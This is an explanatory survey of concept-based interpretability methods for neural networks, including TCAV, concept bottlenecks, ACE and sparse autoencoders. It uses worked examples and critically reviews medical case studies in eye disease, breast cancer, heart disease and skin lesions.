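# Concept-based explanations of AI models in medicine, science, games and planning

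## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation describes what an AI model does using properties that an expert in the subject would name. For example, a radiologist describes a lung nodule by the spikes at its border or the density of its tissue, and a chess coach talks about the safety of the king. The model receives only numbers, such as a grid of brightness values or an encoding of the board, and concept-based methods try to connect those numbers to the expert's vocabulary.

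Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their answers in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer with 512 units turns every image into 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A single activation may not mean anything to a person, so researchers looking for a concept such as "striped" or "malignant-looking border" usually search for a direction in that space.

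### What a heatmap leaves open

Saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over the picture, are a common way to explain an image classifier. The simplest maps show the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Suppose a network rates a lung nodule as probably malignant, and a heatmap highlights the nodule's edge. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* that the heatmap does not show whether the network responded to spiculation (spikes radiating from the border), lobulation (a scalloped outline), an irregular margin or texture, because all of these sit in the same place. *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction* nevertheless treats heat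 around spiculated margins as evidence that the network "learns clinically meaningful spatial cues". The heat could look the same if the network had responded to the brightness of the border. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations*, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with photographs of birds, where the heat usually falls on the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different species look almost identical.

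Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested what people learn from such maps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the object. A network could learn to recognise the object, the caption, or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions, and if it still did well, it had relied on the object. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They correctly identified which mattered more 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered two kinds of map, both from 2017, and newer ones may do better. For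 example, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) draws a separate map for each concept, so the highlighted areas relate to a specific concept rather than to importance in general.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers do not agree on what a concept-based explanation is. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), sorts uses of "concept" into four kinds. The simplest is the symbolic concept, an attribute that people define in advance, such as a beak or a wing colour. The other three are clusters of similar inputs that a network forms without labels, prototypes (training examples or parts of them), and phrases from a written description of a class.

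In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. To qualify, a concept must be teachable to another agent, which must then get better at the task. They studied AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Their definition does not require a concept to have a name, because they were looking for ideas in AlphaZero that human players do not have.

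*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) sets three further requirements for concepts used to explain agents that choose sequences of actions. First, a concept must belong to human knowledge of the domain. In chess, "capturing a queen" qualifies, but "higher Q-value", which refers to the agent's own estimate of future reward, does not. Second, the concept must be relevant to the goal. "King safety" is relevant because the goal is checkmate, but "Knight in A4" by itself is not. Third, the concept must apply to many situations, which rules out a description of the entire board.

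Some real cases count as concepts under one of these definitions but not another. Das and colleagues' definition excludes a chess idea that no human has ever had, yet Schut and colleagues were looking for exactly such ideas (Been Kim is an author of both papers). *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a concept as a yes-or-no function of the situation, so "there is a knight on a4" counts. A definition broad enough to cover nearly all of these uses is "a property or idea, usually one a person could name, that someone uses to explain a model's behaviour".

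### TCAV step by step

Kim and colleagues responded to the problems with saliency maps by letting the user choose the concept to test. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), is post-hoc, meaning that it explains an already trained network without changing it. For example, a user can test whether a classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

1. Collect concept examples: a set of photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. Neither has to come from the network's training data. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.
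2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped activations from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the arrow of length 1 that stands perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector **v**.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with **v**.
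5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the product is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and check that the score holds up.

The fourth step is the heart of the method. Write *a* for the activations that a picture produces and *h*(*a*) for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The product is then a directional derivative:

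S = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε**v**) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · **v**

S is the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly toward "striped". A saliency map also uses derivatives, but it measures how the score changes with each pixel.

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the layer have two units, let **v** = (0.6, 0.8), and take four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Product with **v** |
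|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.8 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 |
| D | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |

Three of the four products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the products, so it doesn't mean that stripes account for three quarters of the decision. If picture D had the gradient (100, 100), its product would be 140 and the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the sizes into account.

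The repetition in the sixth step matters because a linear classifier will produce a vector for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector against many batches of random photographs and use a t-test to check whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5, the value at which a step along **v** raises the class score as often as it lowers it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) instead describes a comparison with the scores of random concepts, whose "concept examples" are themselves random pictures. At one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the t-test.

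Related concepts such as stripes, dots and mesh tend to produce overlapping vectors. To tell them apart, a user can replace the random photographs with pictures of dots and mesh, so that **v** points toward what distinguishes stripes from the other two.

TCAV did well on the captioned pictures, where its scores matched the results of the tests without captions. The networks relied on the object in every condition for cabs, and relied on it more for cucumbers as the captions became less reliable. However, this was a small problem with an answer known in advance. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which Schut and colleagues call a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support. They accept that they may miss concepts with a non-linear representation. The vector also depends on which examples the user picks. Some methods don't need hand-picked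 examples, including sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from the activations alone.

The classifier in the third step can also be used on its own, as a linear probe. Researchers train this linear model to read a concept from a network's activations and measure its accuracy on inputs it has not seen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for studying individual layers and found that linear separation gets steadily easier in deeper layers. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern for objects and people, but colours, which are simpler, were easy to read throughout the network.

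### Building the concepts in

Probes and TCAV take a network as it comes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead force the network to go through the concepts on its way to the answer. A concept bottleneck model has the form

y = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into a short list of concept values and f turns that list into the answer y. The function f never receives x. In their medical example x is an X-ray of a knee, g(x) is a list of ten values for narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs, calcification and so on, and y is the severity of osteoarthritis. The price is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, although some later methods convert one layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck with only a small labelled set.

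In a made-up bottleneck with two concepts, f computes severity as 0.8 × spur + 0.6 × narrowing. For one X-ray, g outputs spur = 2 and narrowing = 1, so the model predicts a severity of 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and corrects its value to 0. The model then runs f again, and the predicted severity drops to 0.6.

The radiologist has carried out an intervention by changing a concept's value inside the model to see whether the output changed as expected. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention in general causal terms as assigning a value to a variable while cutting its dependence on whatever normally determines it. Here the spur value no longer depends on the X-ray.

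Correcting a concept changes a value in the model, not the patient's condition. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, as in an example from Koh and colleagues, reducing the swelling in a real knee would leave the arthritis unchanged, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its estimate. In their knee experiment, replacing two of the ten concept values with the recorded ones cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. These corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the experiment shows the effect of perfectly accurate corrections rather than those a doctor would make at work. Correcting one concept also leaves the others unchanged, even when they normally go together, so correlated concepts may need several corrections. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this problem by modelling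 the correlations.

### Encoded, used, helpful

When a paper reports that a network "knows about" joint-space narrowing, this may mean that the network encodes the concept, that it uses the concept, or that telling people about the concept helps them. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

A network encodes a concept if the concept can be read from its activations. The evidence is a probe that predicts the concept accurately on inputs it was not trained on. Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary network trained to grade knees without concept labels. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.72 on average with the radiologists' values, so the network encoded a good deal about the concepts. They call such accuracy necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation, because the network may carry information about the joint space that has no effect on the grade it gives.

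To show that a network uses a concept, one has to change the concept, hold everything else fixed and observe the output. TCAV does part of this by computing how an infinitesimal step along **v** would change the score. In a strict bottleneck, it is easier to show that the model uses the concept values because f receives no other input, but those values may not measure the concepts they are named after. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, built two models that estimate the malignancy of lung nodules from nodule size and eight attributes that radiologists rate. Raising the spiculation value from the low end of its range to the high end increased the predicted risk by 0.03 on average, so both models used that value. But the value explained only 8 per cent of the variation in radiologists' spiculation ratings in one model and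 17 per cent in the other, so it is a poor measure of spiculation.

A model may also use a concept along with many other things. Yeh and colleagues measure how much a set of concepts captures with a completeness score, which is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone divided by the model's own accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. Their example amounts to a model that reports whether an odd number of coins show heads. Every coin matters, but someone who knows all the coins except one can only guess, so a set of concepts that leaves out one coin has a completeness of 0.

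Testing whether an explanation helps people requires an experiment in which they do a task with and without it. Their ratings of its clarity are a poor substitute because, as Bjøru and colleagues warn, people may find an explanation more understandable because it matches what they expected. Das and colleagues measured people's performance in the game Connect 4 and in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and found that their explanations significantly improved it. However, a separate model, trained on situations that the researchers had annotated with concepts, selects those explanations. The explanations don't come from the agent's activations, so they can help users whether or not the agent encodes those concepts.

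The evidence that TCAV itself helps people is weaker than it may appear. Yeh and colleagues write that workers in the caption experiment almost always identified what the network relied on when they had TCAV scores. But the original account by Kim and colleagues describes only workers who saw saliency maps.

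## Where do the concepts come from?

A researcher can only test a network for stripes after someone has thought of stripes and found pictures of them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 concept bottleneck models, splits this work into choosing and defining the concepts, and connecting each one to patterns in the data so that a model can detect it. Experts usually define a concept first and then label examples, while software often finds a pattern before anyone has named it.

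### Experts and measuring programs

Dermatologists already describe skin in standard terms. A plaque, for instance, is a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule is at least 1 cm high. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of 3,886 photographs labelled for 48 such concepts. Two dermatologists drew up the list using a standard textbook, and a single dermatologist then marked which concepts were present in each photograph. Earlier collections each covered the signs of only one disease, such as seven criteria for melanoma.

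Another dermatologist reviewed the ticks on 323 of the photographs and accepted 97.6 per cent of them. Two more labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well they agreed, because it may include boxes that both sides left empty. The 323 reviewed photographs had on average 3.4 ticks out of a possible 48, so if empty boxes count, a labeller who ticked nothing would have scored about 93 per cent.

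Rare signs are another problem. Redness appears in 2,139 photographs from the larger of SkinCon's two sources, but burrows, the tunnels that scabies mites dig, appear in only five. Daneshjou and colleagues found that linear probes stopped improving at about 50 examples per concept, and only 22 of the 48 concepts had that many in the larger source. They used those 22 to convert an existing skin cancer classifier into a bottleneck. On the 656 photographs from the smaller source, the bottleneck had an AUC of 0.639, compared with 0.595 for the original classifier. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The bottleneck also treated scars as evidence that a lesion was benign, although skin cancers that return after surgery appear near the old scar. Daneshjou and colleagues suspect that the data contained few such cases. A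 correctly labelled concept can thus still get a misleading weight. Developers still use the labels. *DermETAS-SNA LLM* (2025), for example, describes an image encoder trained on SkinCon and then reused to classify 23 categories of skin disease.

Labelling takes much less work when the goal is only a concept vector. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool that helps pathologists find past cases similar to a prostate biopsy. Pathologists listed the concepts that matter for the diagnosis, and two of them marked which concepts they could see in 100 images. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each concept to get its vector, and gave each concept a slider. Moving the slider adds some of the vector to the query image's activations, so the tool returns images with more of the concept.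 Vectors learned from 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to vectors learned from all the labels, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

The sliders worked, in the sense that pathologists who did not know which results came from an adjusted search saw more of the concept in 99 per cent of the adjusted ones. But some vectors carried more than their name. When another pathologist tried to name the concepts from the images alone, "fused glands" drew three extra guesses, two of them for features that tend to accompany fused glands. Users also expected the negative end of that slider to show separate glands and sometimes got tissue without any glands. Cai and colleagues responded by training vectors against an opposing concept, much as a TCAV user can train stripes against dots and mesh. (Some planning systems take their concepts directly from the user who asks for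 an explanation.)

A program can also calculate some concepts without anyone labelling them. Radiomic features are formulas applied to the brightness values inside an outlined part of a scan. One of them is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. A region of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0, and a region whose pixels are spread evenly over four levels has an entropy of 2. A radiologist might call the second region heterogeneous. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues mention a study in which features for increased entropy and for variation in intensity were useful concepts for predicting calcifications. The same scan and outline always produce the same value, which is more than one can expect of human labels. But the formula may not match what a doctor means by the word, since a noisy scanner also raises entropy. Research on chess networks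 takes many of its concepts from a similar source, the terms that conventional chess engines calculate to evaluate a position.

### Phrases matched to images

Since about 2023, text has replaced much of the labelling. A language model can list the visible features of a class, and an image-text model can then detect them. Image-text models learn from captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and its matching text, so a developer can score how well a picture matches any phrase without a labelled example. In Knab and colleagues' table of models, none of the ten from 2020 to 2022 used a language model or image-text model to detect concepts, but about 30 of the roughly 50 from 2025 did.

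Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, applied this approach to colonoscopy. They had 508 images from one hospital in Beijing, of which 192 showed sessile serrated lesions (flat, pale growths that can become cancer and are easy to miss), 170 showed conventional polyps and 146 showed malignant ones. They wrote 62 phrases (24 for serrated lesions, 18 for conventional polyps and 20 for malignant ones) based on three clinical classification systems, instead of asking gastroenterologists to label each image. One phrase was "a colonoscopy image showing pale whitish mucosal surface".

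BiomedCLIP, an image-text model trained on 15 million pairs from the biomedical literature, did the scoring. Ji and colleagues cut each image into overlapping patches, and for every phrase they kept the score of the patch that matched it best:

s_k = max over patches j of cos(p_j, t_k)

Here p_j is the embedding of patch j, t_k is the embedding of phrase k, and cos is their cosine similarity. This gave each image 62 numbers, which served as its concept labels.

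They then trained a bottleneck in which an image network produces 1,536 numbers, a linear layer turns these into 62 concept values, and another linear layer computes the diagnosis from those values. The training loss was

L = classification error + λ × mean squared difference between the concept values and the BiomedCLIP scores

so λ sets how closely the concept values have to follow BiomedCLIP. In the main experiment λ was 1.

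The bottleneck reached an F1 score of 95.20 per cent, and an ordinary network with the same image layers reached 94.97 per cent. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, and these figures average the three classes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.62 to 3.08 percentage points, so it includes zero. Ji and colleagues claim only that the bottleneck did not measurably reduce accuracy. Even that claim needs more testing, because they had no patient identifiers and split the data by image, so pictures of the same polyp may have been in both the training and the test set. The serrated lesions also came as 1280 × 720 images and the other two classes as 1920 × 1080. The researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions, but traces of the original resolution could still have helped both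 networks recognise a serrated lesion.

The check on the concepts was much weaker. No expert labelled the concepts in any of the 508 images, so nobody knows how often a high score for "mucus cap" meant there was one. The accuracy of the diagnosis doesn't show this either, because F1 was still 92.90 per cent when Ji and colleagues set λ to 0, which left the 62 values free to mean anything. In a comparison at a lower λ, a general-purpose image-text model did about as well as BiomedCLIP (93.78 against 93.80 per cent).

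Ji and colleagues also set each of the 62 concept values to zero in turn, which changed F1 by between −0.80 and +0.40 points. They interpret this as evidence that the model weighs many features together, as endoscopists do. The same result would appear if the values largely duplicated each other's information about the diagnosis, and some of the phrases, such as "invasive-appearing mass lesion", come close to stating the diagnosis. They describe the values as model-derived signals, not validated clinical labels, and propose comparing them with gastroenterologists' labels in future work.

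### Concepts cut out of class-labelled images

A phrase list still limits the explanation to concepts that a person or language model listed. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, an algorithm designed to find concepts that nobody had suggested. It needs only a trained classifier and a set of images from one class.

1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each one into segments of similar colour and texture. ACE does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to catch whole objects, parts of objects and textures.
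2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, run it through the network and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Group segments whose activations lie close together. The method is k-means clustering, which assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats. Segments far from their centre are thrown out.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as the concept examples for one concept, and calculate its TCAV score for the class.

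For police vans, the high-scoring clusters included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the vans mattered little. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. A TCAV user would have discovered the importance of jerseys only by thinking to test for them.

Thirty people judged ACE's clusters of image segments. Shown six segments, five of them from the same concept, they picked out the odd one 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. So the clusters looked coherent but often had no obvious name.

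To check that the network used the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 images. When they removed the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. Images with pieces missing are unlike the network's training images, which may account for some of those errors. In another test, the researchers pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages.

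ACE can find only concepts that are visible within a single segment of an image, so it misses relations between distant parts, such as a difference in size between the two lungs. The segmentation program also produces some meaningless pieces, and ACE relies on the network itself to determine which pieces are similar. ACE's clusters have still been used in place of expert labels, for example to train a variant of the concept bottleneck in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023).

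### Whether the concepts are enough

Concepts with high TCAV scores may still have a low completeness score. The formula for completeness comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Split the model f into the layers that compute the activations and the remaining layers h, which turn activations into class scores. Let v(x) be the concept scores of an input x, which measure how closely its activations match each concept vector. Then

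η = ( max_g P[ y = argmax h(g(v(x))) ] − a ) / ( P[ y = argmax f(x) ] − a )

where y is the correct label, argmax picks the class with the highest score, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and g is a function that translates concept scores back into activations. In practice g is a small network with 500 hidden units, and it is the only part that needs training when the concepts are given.

Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes with an accuracy of 0.90, and the best g reaches 0.70 from the concept scores. Guessing gives 0.10, so η = (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues send the scores back through h, instead of training a new classifier on them, so that the test depends on the architecture and weights of the model being explained.

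They also use the score to find concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and g together to make the model's predictions as recoverable as possible. It also rewards vectors that lie close to their nearest image patches and penalizes vectors that resemble each other. Another calculation, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness score among the concepts. If concept A alone scores 0.4, concept B alone scores 0.2 and both together score 0.8, then A adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its share is the average, 0.5, and B gets the remaining 0.3.

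A set of concepts can have high completeness without being meaningful. Yeh and colleagues note in their review that even a random direction in activation space carries some information about the answer, so enough random directions could score well. The score also compares accuracies, and two predictors can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

Later work has changed both how completeness is calculated and what it measures. For one yes-or-no concept and a model with yes-or-no answers, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that makes training g unnecessary. The formula amounts to guessing the model's usual answer when the concept is present and its usual answer when it is absent. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) drops accuracy and defines incompleteness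 as the smallest typical difference between the model's outputs and those of any function of the concepts. A set of concepts then has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Features learned without labels

Sparse autoencoders don't need class labels either. They are small networks that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a model, with the aim of rewriting each list of activations as a combination of a few features. If a is the list of activations, then

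encoder: z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

decoder: â = W_d z + b_d

loss: ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The encoder computes a strength zᵢ for every feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with 0. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of W_d) and adds the results to get a reconstruction â. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly 0 for any given input. There are usually many more features than activations. The directions are kept at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

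Suppose a layer has two units and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two features, or with a strength of 2 on the third alone. The strengths total 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95, slightly short of the 2 needed for a perfect reconstruction, because the penalty also reduces the strengths of the features still in use.

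At this point the features are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher collects the images that activate it most strongly, looks at where in each image it is active, and tries to identify what the images have in common. According to Knab and colleagues, some projects now use language models or image-text models to do this. Either way, the name is a hypothesis, and a name that fits the 20 strongest examples may not fit the many weaker ones. Retraining the autoencoder can also produce different features.

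Kůr and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers sparse autoencoders along with other methods that rebuild activations from concepts:

incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the typical change in the model's output when â replaces a, and L is the largest factor by which the model's later layers can magnify a change in the activations. If the reconstruction is typically off by 0.1 and L is 5, the output is typically off by no more than 0.5. The bound is of little use when L is large. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the features, since an autoencoder that copied the activations would have no reconstruction error but would explain nothing.

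People may not yet have words for unlabelled features or for the concepts that Schut and colleagues drew from AlphaZero's search trees. The table compares the sources of concepts on this point and three others.

| Source | Labelling cost | Who names the concept | Can it lie outside existing vocabulary? | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | High for a full dataset; about 20 images per concept for a vector | The experts, in advance | No | Rare concepts have too few examples, and a vector picks up features that accompany the concept |
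| Measuring programs | None per image once the region is outlined | Whoever wrote the formula | Sometimes, because a formula need not match a term that experts use | The formula responds to something else, such as scanner noise |
| Text and image-text models | Very low | Whoever wrote the phrases, whether a person or a language model | Rarely | The score does not track the phrase, and nobody checks it against expert labels |
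| Segments of class-labelled images (ACE) | Class labels only | People who look at the clusters afterwards | Yes, if a segment can show it | Segments are meaningless, or people disagree about what a cluster shows |
| Sparse autoencoders | None for training; some effort to name the features | People or language models, afterwards | Yes | The name fits only the strongest examples, or the features change when training is repeated |

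## Do medical models rely on the signs doctors use?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested whether trained networks' answers depended on clinical concepts in eye disease, breast cancer, heart disease, skin cancer and intensive care. They took most of the concepts from textbooks, grading systems and measurements that doctors already use. The networks are old, but researchers still use versions of the same tests.

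### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow). Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicted the grade from photographs of the retina, and reviewed the results with a doctor. They used signs that doctors look for as concepts, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), which are typical of grade 1, and scars from laser treatment, which are typical of advanced disease.

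For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores, and a sign they do not use for that grade had a low one. However, one of the relevant signs, laser scars, is unusual because it shows that someone has already treated the eye. A network that relies on laser scars could look accurate on a dataset but be less useful for undiagnosed patients.

For grade 1, the score for microaneurysms was high, as expected, but so was the score for another category of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. The network also often rated grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give the second sign less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues do not report trying that, so we don't know whether it would have reduced the errors.

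The TCAV score also leaves part of the mistake unexplained. It shows that for a large share of grade 1 eyes, a small step toward the grade 2 sign would raise the network's score for grade 1. But the network rates an eye as grade 2 only when its score for grade 2 is higher, so the sign would have to raise the grade 2 score by more than the grade 1 score.

TCAV measures how a model's score for a grade responds to a concept such as microaneurysms in the retina, and it gives a result whether or not a particular eye has any. The 2020 review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* incorrectly describes TCAV as having detected microaneurysms, but it is right that presence or absence is too crude for many clinical concepts, such as the shape or texture of a structure.

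### Concepts with a scale

The Nottingham system for grading breast cancer takes into account how the cell nuclei vary in size, shape and texture, and none of these is simply present or absent. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced TCAV's linear classifier with a linear regression. For each image patch j they measured the concept, for example the average area of the nuclei, and called the value c_j. If a_j is the list of activations for that patch, the regression looks for the vector **v** that makes

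c_j ≈ **v** · a_j

as accurate as possible over all the patches. This regression concept vector points toward larger nuclei. Its dot product with the gradient of the tumour score is the network's sensitivity to the concept, as in TCAV. The quality of the fit, R², is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression captures, so it shows how well the network encodes the concept.

Graziani and colleagues combined the two in a relevance score,

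Br = R² × μ / σ

where μ is the average sensitivity over the test patches and σ is its standard deviation. Take a concept with an R² of 0.5. If half the patches have a sensitivity of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, then μ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and Br is 1. If the two halves are at −0.1 and 0.5, μ is still 0.2, but σ is 0.3 and Br falls to 0.33.

The researchers proposed Br partly because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. But multiplying every sensitivity by ten would also leave Br unchanged, since μ and σ would both grow tenfold. Br instead measures how consistent an effect is. The researchers also divided all the scores by the largest one, so the most relevant concept always gets 1 or −1, however weak its effect is.

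Their network learned to tell tumour from normal tissue using more than 40,000 patches from lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients. It was right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent for a leading classifier of the period. The concept measurements came from 300 patches of breast tissue in a separate dataset in which the nuclei were outlined.

The two texture measures that stood out were contrast and correlation. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast inside the nuclei pushed patches toward "tumour". Correlation, which is high when a pixel's brightness is easy to predict from its neighbours, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it pushed patches away from "tumour". Graziani and colleagues think this agrees with the Nottingham system, in which unusually dark nuclei are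 a sign of abnormality. The match is loose, because a nucleus can be dark without having much contrast.

The regression also helped rule out a bad concept, the Euler number, which describes the holes in a shape. Its vector changed so much from run to run that it was probably a random direction. TCAV still gave the concept a p-value of 0.01, at the researchers' cutoff. With Br, the poor fit pulled the score to about zero, and the p-value was 1.0.

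According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), another review, Yeche and colleagues used regression concept vectors in 2019 to look for the radiomic features that mattered when networks classified calcifications and masses in patches of mammograms. They also introduced a score that, unlike Br and TCAV, does not depend on the layer, so researchers can compare a concept's importance across a network.

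In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) turned measurements from heart scans into yes-or-no concepts. The scans came from 10,816 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, 778 of whom had coronary artery disease. The network received outlines of the heart's chambers at 50 moments of a heartbeat and predicted who had the disease, with an AUC of 0.78. For each measurement, the researchers set aside 5,000 people and used the 1,000 with the lowest values and the 1,000 with the highest as concept examples.

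| Concept | Test cases in which it raised the disease score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate (how fast the ventricle fills) | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate (how fast it empties) | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction (share of its blood pumped out) | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low atrial filling rate (inflow from the atrium) | 58.2% | 0.005 |

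All five measurements point in the direction a cardiologist would expect. Their ranking is less certain, because four of them come from the same curve of blood volume over time, and a heart that fills slowly may also empty slowly. Clough and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random vectors. Even a single random direction can score far from 50 per cent, since the gradients for different patients may point in much the same direction.

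None of the 5,000 people in the study had coronary artery disease, though, so the vectors could not simply have separated the sick from the healthy. The network could also turn activations back into pictures. When the researchers added or subtracted the vector for low peak ejection rate, the contraction of the ventricle visibly changed, which is evidence that the vector represented that sign. A version trained on raw scans had an AUC of 0.81, but its pictures were too blurred for this check.

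### Skin lesions

The closest agreement with a textbook came from dermatology. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues studied a Brazilian laboratory's network, trained on 9,640 images to recognise melanomas, ordinary moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). They took the concepts from derm7pt (823 suitable images) and PH² (200 images), two public datasets that record the signs dermatologists use. They trained 20 classifiers per concept and compared the TCAV scores with those of 50 random vectors.

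With the larger dataset, the classifiers for all the concepts did better than the random baseline, so the network encoded every concept to some degree. Many classifiers were close to chance with the smaller dataset, which Lucieri and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples. For instance, only 25 of the 200 images showed regression structures (areas of scar-like whiteness or fine grey-blue dots). The team left out every concept whose classifier was less than 55 per cent accurate.

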